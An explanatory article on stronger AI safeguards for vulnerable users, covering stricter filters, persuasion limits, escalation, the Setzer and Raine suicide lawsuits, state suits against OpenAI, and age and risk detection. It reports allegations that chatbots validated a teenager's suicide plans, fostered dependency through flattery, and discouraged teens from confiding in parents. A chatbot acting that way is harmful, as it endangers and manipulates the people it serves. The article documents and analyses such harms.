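# Stronger AI safeguards for vulnerable users: stricter filters, limits on persuasion and escalation to human staff

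## What elevated safeguards are and why they were introduced

An elevated safeguard is a protection that an AI service applies to some users or conversations in addition to its defaults. The service may withhold more from a fourteen-year-old than from an adult, restrict how a chatbot may influence someone who has grown dependent on it, or bring in a human when a user seems to be in serious danger. Companies design these measures for vulnerable users, meaning people who are more likely than most to be harmed by an AI system or less able to protect themselves from it. Vulnerability can be permanent, last for years, as in childhood, or last only a couple of weeks, as it may for an adult in a manic episode.

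Most of these protections are recent. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, at first had a single standard of behaviour for all users. As the service grew, OpenAI added protections for users it knew to be under 18. It has added more since 2025, under pressure from bereaved families and, in 2026, from state governments.

### The default layers

*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company protects ChatGPT's users in general. A language model learns from a large body of text, and its developer then trains it further on examples of wanted and unwanted replies. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond to people who talk of hurting themselves with sympathy and encouragement to seek help. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025),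 a later post, explains the procedure. Staff write a detailed guide to one kind of conversation, describing ideal and undesired replies. Outside clinicians review the company's definitions, and some of them write ideal replies. OpenAI then trains the model and measures whether undesired replies have become rarer. This training makes safe replies more likely but does not guarantee that any particular reply will be safe.

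A second layer therefore checks what the model produces. A classifier is a model that sorts messages, conversations or accounts into categories such as "possible suicide risk". OpenAI uses classifiers to find replies that go against the safety training, and blocks them automatically. The classifier has to rate how severe a reply is, and someone at the company has to decide how severe a reply must be to get blocked. OpenAI conceded that some content it should have blocked had got through, usually because the classifier had rated its severity too low.

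*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also has rules about who can use ChatGPT. It is intended for people aged 13 and over, and users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. OpenAI can close the accounts of people who break its rules, but age rules have little effect unless the company can tell how old users are.

The most visible layer is the crisis message. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to outside help, such as a helpline or an emergency service. In the United States it gives 988, the national suicide and crisis line; in the United Kingdom, the Samaritans; and elsewhere, an international directory of helplines. It also suggests taking a break during very long sessions. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* says most prominent AI companies already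 use a range of responses, from hotline referrals to "grounding", a therapeutic technique that brings a person's attention back to their immediate surroundings. The paper grew out of a March 2026 workshop with AI developers, clinicians and people with lived experience.

A service shows a crisis message to anyone who types the same alarming words, and it handles their next message under the same rules as before. This may look like special treatment because only people who say something alarming see it, but the service is responding to one sentence and has not yet made a judgment about the person or the conversation.

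### Three departures from the default

An elevated safeguard starts when the service places a user or a conversation in a category, and different rules apply for as long as the category holds. The category may be lasting, such as age, or temporary, such as distress. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that, according to the company, these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Default and elevated protection often use the same tools. OpenAI applies its blocking classifiers to everyone, for example, but sets them more strictly for minors and for people who have not logged in.

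Stricter filters are the most familiar kind of elevated safeguard. A filter is any rule or system that blocks, shortens or changes what the model may say. If a thirteen-year-old asks for a horror story, for example, a stricter filter might allow a haunted house and footsteps on the stairs but leave out the detailed injuries that an adult's version would include. OpenAI told Levy that its safeguards for teenagers are meant to keep most sexual, violent or gory material away from them, along with content about self-harm and eating disorders. A stricter filter can also produce a safe completion, a reply that leaves out the dangerous detail and still helps, instead of a refusal.

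Limits on persuasion restrict how the system may influence a user, whatever information it gives. They mainly target manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them, bypassing their judgment or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them reasons. OpenAI published a sample exchange in which a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks the user, explains that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to people harder. A chatbot built to hold attention could instead accept the compliment and encourage the user to keep talking to it.

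Escalation means passing a case from the AI system to a human who can judge it and act. If a user writes that they mean to end their life tonight, the service might alert an adult whom the user named in advance. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering such alerts but had not introduced them. It described human review only for danger to other people. A small team read the conversations of users who seemed to be planning violence, could ban their accounts, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. For users planning suicide, OpenAI described a sympathetic reply and a helpline number. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the private nature of what people tell ChatGPT.

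### Two deaths and what followed

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a companion chatbot service that people use for ongoing emotional or social interaction. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to Dawn, and that the chatbot had presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) reports that her lawyers stressed that Character.AI had few if any ways to protect him or notify an adult. Their complaint was about the lack of an elevated safeguard, which would have treated a child in trouble differently from other users.

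Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee, protected the chatbot's output. The judge rejected the argument and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

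Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who lived in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. On August 26, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him, and that it validated and assisted his plans. According to figures from the family's side in the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more often than Adam did, and the self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold as the conversation went on. The organisation was an expert consultant to the family's lawyers. The parents argue, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the situation was but did not end the conversation because the company put engagement first.

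OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that, by his own account, he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT.

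These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between. If the family is right about the flags and OpenAI is right about the referrals, detection and crisis messages were both working, but a boy in growing danger stayed in the same conversation with the same model. No court has ruled on whether a different response would have saved him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including Raine, in early 2026. The families were still in court that December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

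OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 account, published on the day the Raines filed suit, that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, offer an answer that its training should have prevented. The company was also still working out how to make the model respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

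This weakness mostly affects people who are more likely to need protection. Someone who confides in a chatbot night after night builds up the long history in which the default protections are least dependable, while someone with a passing question leaves after a few messages. Two months later OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations, on a new test it had built from scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail them. That is a real improvement if it carries over to ordinary use, but a test of selected cases cannot show whether it does.

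### The states go to court

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that by June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, was investigating OpenAI. Florida sued the company that month. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Texas followed on October 23.

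Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, read the eight October 14 complaints and found that the primary charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its product, particularly to parents. The examples of harm include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also describe some guardrails as easy to get around. They cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependency, and they accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends.

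A charge of deception depends on the difference between what a company promised and what it sold. A state might therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and such a win would not settle whether it did.

OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with enhanced guardrails and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a digest of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. The Texas suit makes the most far-reaching demands. Attorney General Ken Paxton wants the court to make OpenAI block minors from the product altogether and get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy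 backing from Elon Musk, whose own AI product competes with ChatGPT. This doesn't affect whether the allegations are true, but it is a reason to wait for the evidence.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress or dependence. The table keeps OpenAI's wording for each category because the wording matters. The last column multiplies each share by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, as the Australian Psychological Society did for the first two rows.

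| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" | 0.15% | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.2 million |
| "Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| "Potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

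Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, as in delusions or hallucinations. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy, often with grandiose ideas and little sleep. One person can show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice.

OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially. Conversations like these are so rare that a small change in the counting method changes the result considerably. The company also accepted some false positives, in which the system flags people who are not at risk, in order to miss fewer who are. Each flag is a judgment about text, and no clinician examined these users. The figures also don't show what happened to them afterwards.

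Above all, the figures cannot show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Among 800 million people, many would have suicidal thoughts or psychosis in any given week even without chatbots, and some turn to a chatbot because they are already desperate and nobody else is awake. To find out whether the chatbot makes things worse, a researcher would need a comparison, such as similar people who do not use it, or the same people before they started. OpenAI's percentages include no such comparison, so they cannot rule out harm either. A chatbot could be driving a few hundred people a week deeper into crisis without visibly changing a share of 0.15%.

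The figures do give a rough idea of the workload. If 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, at least 170,000 do so on an average day. The small team that OpenAI described in August 2025 for reviewing threats of violence could not read that many conversations, let alone answer them. A service that wants to bring in human staff must first decide which of these people need human help.

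## Who counts as a vulnerable user

A chatbot could harm almost anyone who is in a bad enough state, so a service that reserves some protections for vulnerable users has to decide who they are. Some definitions cover groups, such as children, elderly people or people with a psychiatric diagnosis. Others are based on a person's present state, such as a suicidal crisis, grief, mania or drunkenness. A definition can also be based on the person's relation to the product, including whether they depend on it, have anyone else to talk to, and could get the same help elsewhere.

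For example, a 45-year-old woman whose husband died last month now talks to a companion chatbot until three every morning. She belongs to none of the groups usually considered vulnerable. A definition based on a person's current state would cover her while she grieves, perhaps for a few months. Her attachment to the chatbot may outlast her grief, and then only a definition that accounts for the product would cover her.

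An experiment from Singapore suggests how much the product can matter. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated six users at risk of suicide, ranging from teenagers to an elderly person. All six are socially isolated, but only four have a psychiatric diagnosis or a family history of one. Each held 20-turn conversations with several products. An AI judge counted an average of 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation for companion apps and 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. The division is rough, since Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, did about as badly as the companion apps. But the simulated users were the same throughout, so neither their group nor their state can explain the difference.

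### Labels and layers

Medical ethicists debated who counts as vulnerable long before chatbots existed. In 1979 the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects in the United States, named groups that needed special protection, among them the very sick and people living in institutions. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reviews the objections to such labels. Critics say the labels are too narrow because they reduce vulnerability to doubt about whether someone can consent, and so overlook the fully competent patient whose researcher has a conflict of interest. They also say the lists became too broad, growing until they covered nearly everyone. Keeping children, pregnant women and people with mental illness out of studies to protect them also left doctors knowing less about how to treat them.

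The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers. In one of her examples, cited in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, a woman is vulnerable because she lives in a country that limits her reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman. Being poor and illiterate would add further layers. People acquire and lose layers one at a time. Some layers lie dormant until a trigger activates them, as *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains, and some have cascading effects. A man who loses his job may also lose his daily company and then start drinking.

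Layers of vulnerability are harder to apply than group labels. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* describes researchers who tried to find the most vulnerable people in communities in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam. Asking local informants often produced a list of groups and little information about what put those people at risk. A company with hundreds of millions of users will also be tempted to use lists, because a computer can check them.

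### Dependence and the duties it creates

Labels and layers both leave open who owes the protection. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that people are responsible for whoever is vulnerable to their actions and choices, including people to whom they have promised nothing. In this sense, a person is always vulnerable to a particular party and a particular threat, as a child is to her parents' neglect. The more one party can affect the other's interests, the more it has to protect them. The opportunity for exploitation is greatest when one party controls something that the other needs and cannot get elsewhere.

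On this view, the company behind the widow's chatbot has a duty to her because it can change the character's personality, raise the price or shut the service down overnight, and she has nobody else to talk to at the hour she uses it. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not remove that duty.

Goodin thinks it makes no difference how the dependence arose. The philosopher Eva Kittay disagrees, and chatbots make her objection more persuasive, because a company that designed its product to make people attached seems to owe them more than a company whose spreadsheet assistant a user happened to grow attached to. Rogers and colleagues agree with Kittay. They also worry that a duty to protect people, without equal concern for their own choices, encourages paternalism.

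Their alternative sorts vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. For example, a flood may leave an insured family in a rich country vulnerable for a few weeks but a poor family elsewhere vulnerable permanently. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, unjust institutions and sometimes policies meant to help.

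Rogers and colleagues' main example of such a policy comes from Australia, where a 2007 inquiry into the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory stressed the importance of local control. The federal government responded with an emergency programme that largely bypassed the communities. It suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act, sent in more police and restricted where Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments. Some communities welcomed some of these measures, but the programme's review board found "intense hurt and anger" at being singled out by race, and concluded that resistance had made the programme less effective than it could have been. According to Rogers and colleagues, the programme also exposed Aboriginal people to penalties and official intrusion that other Australians did not face.

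If a chatbot service locks a user's account because they mentioned suicidal thoughts, the user may lose the only place where they talked about those thoughts, and may not mention them next time.

Even a good taxonomy can become another set of labels. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, which examines the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, warns that ethics committees may tick the boxes and neglect anything the list leaves out.

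### Definitions that regulators use

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care.

The FCA names four drivers of vulnerability. Health covers illness, disability and addiction. Life events include bereavement, job loss and the end of a relationship. Resilience is the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock. Capability covers literacy, digital skills, knowledge of money and access to help.

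Most of this also applies to chatbots. Capability would need to be redefined, because chatbot users most need to know that the chatbot is not a person and may agree with them too readily. The FCA's examples also leave out attachment to the product, presumably because people rarely become attached to a current account.

In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 49% of UK adults showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability, including 53% of those aged 18 to 24 and 44% of those aged 75 and over. The comparison between age groups is unreliable because the figure for the older group was about 58% in 2022, and part of the fall reflects a change in how the FCA weighted its sample. The survey now probably under-counts people who rarely go online. Old age still looks like a poor proxy for vulnerability.

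The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk rather than an on-off category, and accepts that not everyone with one of these characteristics is vulnerable. If a chatbot company gave elevated safeguards to everyone with any of them, about half of British adults would qualify. The FCA also advises firms not to use the word "vulnerable" with customers, and to concentrate on the harm customers might suffer and how to respond.

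EU consumer law usually takes as its standard the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the wording that Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* quotes. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, describes an important exception in Article 5(3) of the directive on *Unfair Commercial Practices*. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader was in a position to foresee the effect. The standard is then the average member of that group.

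The widow would probably fall outside this exception. Grief is not an infirmity, she may not be credulous, and people who confide in a chatbot at night are hardly a clearly identifiable group. But the foreseeability condition could be easier to meet for a chatbot than for a shop, since users describe their troubles to it in writing.

Some campaigners want to start from the assumption that anyone can be vulnerable online. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends redefining the average consumer to reflect this. The DSA Observatory (2026) would treat exploiting "digital vulnerability" as a breach of a trader's professional duties. The European Commission planned a legislative initiative, the Digital Fairness Act, for the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*.

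Treating everyone as vulnerable makes sense for rules about how companies may design their products, because those rules protect all users. But it does not help a company decide which conversation a human should read first. Goodin's theory has the same problem, since nearly everyone is vulnerable to somebody. He replies, in a passage quoted by Rogers and colleagues, that the principle is above all "an argument for aiding those in dire need".

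### China's age groups

In April 2026 China's internet regulator published interim rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, Xiamen University legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) object that the rules sort users by age alone, into minors, adults and elderly people, and give special protection to minors and elderly people. Adults with a serious mental illness get no special category, although Dong and Wang consider them especially prone to confusion and dependence. The scholars point out that China's Civil Code considers both age and mental condition in determining a person's legal capacity, and that the EU's AI Act also takes account of disability and of social and economic circumstances.

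The phrase "age alone" overstates the gap. Dong and Wang acknowledge that another article of the rules covers identifying users at risk and intervening in emergencies. The rules still lack ongoing protection for adults who are unwell but not in crisis.

Dong and Wang would add mental condition as a second criterion for vulnerability. Before a user opened an especially immersive feature, such as a customised emotional partner, the provider would assess them with questionnaires and behavioural signs, much as a broker has to check whether an investment suits a client. It would assess them again if their behaviour changed markedly. Users could submit medical evidence, contest the result and have a human review it. Dong and Wang rule out using the results for commercial profiling or differential pricing, and warn against labelling or discriminating against people.

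Parts of the proposal work against that warning. If a clinician's report and the provider's assessment disagree, the proposal calls for favouring the more cautious one, so a questionnaire could outweigh a psychiatrist's all-clear. It would also require providers to get a designated contact's consent before offering emotional companionship to someone with an intellectual disability or a mental health problem, but it also states that the contact should not control access. It is hard to see how both rules can hold if the contact refuses.

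According to the FCA, 17% of UK adults, or nine million people, had a mental health condition in 2024. A British version of the rule could require all of them to find someone to approve their use of a companion chatbot. *Shared decision making in mental health* makes the underlying objection that people who share the label may have quite different vulnerabilities, or none.

### Five hard cases

The table shows whether each kind of definition would cover five people whom a chatbot service might plausibly meet.

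| Person | By group | By present state | By relation to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm adult with a past suicide attempt | Yes, perhaps for life | No, unless a crisis begins | Only if dependent on the chatbot |
| Mature 17-year-old | Yes, until her birthday | No | Only if dependent on the chatbot |
| Novelist writing about suicide | No | No, but her words may suggest it | No |
| Lonely user who says the chatbot helps | No | Usually not | Yes |
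| Elderly person whom a fraudster is deceiving | Yes, because of age | Not while he feels fine | Only if the chatbot plays a part in the fraud |

Suppose an adult who attempted suicide six years ago is well now and wants help planning a kitchen. The attempt still matters because it raises his long-term risk. But a rule covering everyone with a past attempt would keep him under crisis restrictions indefinitely, and he might find the chatbot evasive whenever he mentioned his medication. Rogers and colleagues distinguish "dispositional" vulnerabilities, which are only potential, from "occurrent" ones, which are pressing. Everyone is vulnerable to hunger, for example, but most people in rich countries do not face it today. A safeguard based on this distinction would not apply to him until something changed, such as a divorce or a message about wanting to die, and would then respond sooner than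 it would for someone with no known attempt. This would require the service to remember his attempt, which he may not want.

A 17-year-old may have better judgment than many adults. An age rule still covers her until she turns 18, though her judgment doesn't change that day. However, a fixed age is predictable and spares teenagers an assessment of their maturity, although a service that estimates ages will misclassify some people. If the rule only keeps gore out of her horror stories for a few months, it does her little harm. It does more harm if it also withholds information about contraception or how to help a friend who self-harms. The same age limit can therefore be reasonable for one protection and a bad idea for another.

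The novelist isn't vulnerable under any of the definitions, but she gets caught because a service has to infer a person's state from text, and a convincing scene about despair contains the same words as a confession. The service can't rely on the word "novel" either, since someone in danger can use fiction as a cover, and novelists have crises too. It can avoid having to determine who is asking for the most dangerous details by withholding workable methods from everyone. The novelist can still write about her character's last evening, the phone call he doesn't make and the sister who finds the letter. She loses some technical accuracy, but most such scenes don't need it.

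The lonely user is the hardest of the five cases, because he counts as vulnerable only through his relation to the product and he denies that there is a problem. He may be right. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that one in ten Singapore residents turn to chatbots for companionship, and that these people are concentrated among the socially isolated. It would be odd to presume that all of them are mistaken about what comforts them. But when someone comes to depend on something, others may notice the harm before he does. Goodin's account helps because it places the responsibility on the company, which can avoid making him feel guilty for logging off, or raising the price once he is attached, without deciding whether the friendship is good for him. Cutting him off "for his own good" would risk the pathogenic kind of harm. Stronger steps need evidence beyond the hours he spends, such as signs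 that he has stopped sleeping or dropped his friends.

An elderly man believes he has met a widow online and asks a chatbot to help him write to his bank about a large transfer. He is cheerful, so a system that looks for distress wouldn't flag him. His age puts him in a protected group, but that group's usual protections may have nothing to do with fraud. A recently divorced man of 40 could fall for the same story, and a rule for the over-70s wouldn't cover him. In Goodin's terms, the older man is vulnerable to a particular person who wants his money. EU law on unfair practices is little help to him because it governs what traders do to consumers, and the chatbot's provider isn't deceiving him. Like a target of any age, he needs the chatbot to notice the pattern of a new acquaintance, urgency, secrecy and a transfer, and to suggest that he call his bank or his daughter before he pays.

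### One category or several

These five people need different things, so a single "vulnerable user" setting would serve most of them badly. The elderly man would get self-harm filters but no warning about the transfer. The man planning his kitchen would get a helpline number he doesn't need. A service that treats vulnerability as layers would attach each safeguard to a particular risk, so it could remove one without removing the rest.

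The definition of vulnerability also determines how long a safeguard should last. Group membership changes slowly, so a company can attach a protection to the account until a known date or a successful appeal. A crisis can begin mid-conversation and may be over by the following week, so its safeguard must start within minutes and have an end date. Dependence shows only over weeks of use, and the remedy is often to change how the product behaves towards everyone, so the company doesn't have to single out dependent users.

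Classifying people as vulnerable can also change what they disclose. In research for the FCA, most customers who told their financial firm about a vulnerability got suitable help, but some others held back because they feared a worse deal. Chatbot users have the same reason to hold back if mentioning a bad night mainly gets them a more restricted chatbot.

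## How a service identifies vulnerable users, and how often it errs

A chatbot service has to work out which users are fourteen or in crisis, usually without asking them. Its only evidence is what they entered when they signed up, a record of when and how they use the product, and the text they type.

The service can flag someone who isn't at risk (a false positive) or miss someone who is (a false negative). Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the service flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Lowering the score at which a classifier flags someone increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

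### What users and others report

The simplest signal is what users say about themselves, such as their age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 is automatically placed in the teen version. Few adults pretend to be teenagers, so stated age produces few false positives, but it misses every teenager who claims to be an adult. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the Family Online Safety Institute tried ChatGPT with a simulated teen account in November 2025 and found weaknesses in its age checks.

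A date of birth doesn't reveal grief or mania. Users may mention these later, or someone who knows them may contact the company. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has procedures for assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is in user reports and third-party referrals. A sister who has heard about a plan first-hand may provide more information than any classifier, but most users in trouble don't have a relative who contacts Anthropic.

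### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI estimates account holders' ages to find teenagers who register as adults. It described the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began the rollout in January 2026.

OpenAI uses a model that combines several signals to estimate whether a ChatGPT account probably belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user stated. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal carries.

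If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT turns on the teen protections. OpenAI says its policy is to do the same when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. The account stays open, and a user moved out of the adult version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

An adult wrongly classified as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. Until then the prediction can change, so an adult can lose the adult version after months of using it. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always" have a simple way to appeal. It now warns on its help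 page that verification isn't available for every account, although adults who lose the adult version because of an updated prediction can verify their age at any time.

All of these signals except the stated age are indirect. A service could mistake a 34-year-old maths teacher for a pupil if the teacher opened an account last month and asks about algebra homework at four in the afternoon. It could also mistake a fifteen-year-old for an adult if he uses his mother's old account.

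OpenAI has not published an error rate for either mistake. The Wall Street Journal obtained one figure, repeated in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, showing that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. The figure dates from early 2026 or before, and the system may have improved since. Sending doubtful cases to the teen version does not solve this problem, because the model can misclassify a minor with high confidence.

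Some adults have got stuck in the teen version of ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many. If 900 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults, misclassifying 1% of them would affect nine million people.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, is the most direct outside test. The institute belongs to the children's media organisation Common Sense Media and is partly funded by AI companies. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them repeatedly over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

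Test accounts lack a real teenager's months of after-school use, so the model had less information. But OpenAI says it chooses the teen version when information is incomplete, and a user's statement that she is 13 is about the clearest signal text can provide. Either the policy does little for accounts with an adult birth date, or the model gives such statements very little weight.

Anthropic also plans to infer from behaviour whether a Claude user is under 18, according to heise online's *Youth protection*.

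### From one message to many conversations

A system can use weeks of account activity to estimate a user's age, but a suicidal crisis may begin and end in one evening, so the service has to react to what the user is writing now.

The cheapest method is to run a classifier on each message separately, which works fairly well when people speak plainly. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a detection system from the company Sword Health, where most of them work, on two public collections of single texts, one of short prompts and one of Reddit posts. In each collection, the system flagged 88% of the texts that expressed a risk of self-harm. It correctly cleared 98% of the safe prompts and 94% of the safe Reddit posts.

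Many messages are ambiguous. "Who could look after my dog?" is an ordinary question from someone planning a holiday, but it is alarming from someone who wrote an hour earlier that there was no point in going on. A model has to read the whole conversation to tell the difference.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognize context in conversations involving suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In tests on long conversations designed to be difficult, safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and 30% would still be a poor result.

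A service that reads the whole conversation can still miss the risk when someone mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another. OpenAI was still working on this problem in August 2025. Now, in rare, high-risk situations, a specially trained model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI again did not publish the starting rate.

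OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a mistake in a summary can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later chats.

A system can also rely too much on a user's history. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. No parent received an alert, because alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that one tester in the same test, posing as a 13-year-old, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes. Another kept going for half an hour and mentioned needing a plan to end it. Even an hour of such talk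 produced no alert.

The institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. Outsiders can see only whether an alert arrives, so it is also possible that ChatGPT detected the danger but OpenAI's rules did not require an alert. In either case, the parents of a child whose first crisis came on a new account would have received no alert.

### A safety layer tested on simulated patients

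Sword Health designed its detection system mainly for whole conversations. A small classifier reads each new message together with everything before it, and errs on the side of flagging. A larger model, GPT-5-chat, then reviews each flag. It dismisses flags raised by figures of speech, academic discussion, or accounts of past events with no sign of present danger. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for a suitable reply.

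Areias and colleagues created 200 fictional patients based on real mental health posts. A language model played the patients in conversations with two chatbots. Three to five licensed psychologists read each of the 662 conversations and marked the messages that showed a risk requiring action. The researchers counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist marked a message in it. A safety system was running in 400 of the conversations. It identified 92% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the others.

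It did much worse on individual messages, flagging only 57% of those that counted as risky. Part of the reason is timing. This is how its first flag compared with the psychologists' first mark in the 264 risky conversations:

| When the system raised its first flag | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Before the psychologists | 5 |
| At the same message | 146 |
| One message later | 37 |
| Two or more messages later | 55 |
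| Never | 21 |

A two-message delay in identifying a vulnerable user matters a great deal if the user asks for something dangerous in the meantime, though it may not matter if the user sinks into despair over several hours.

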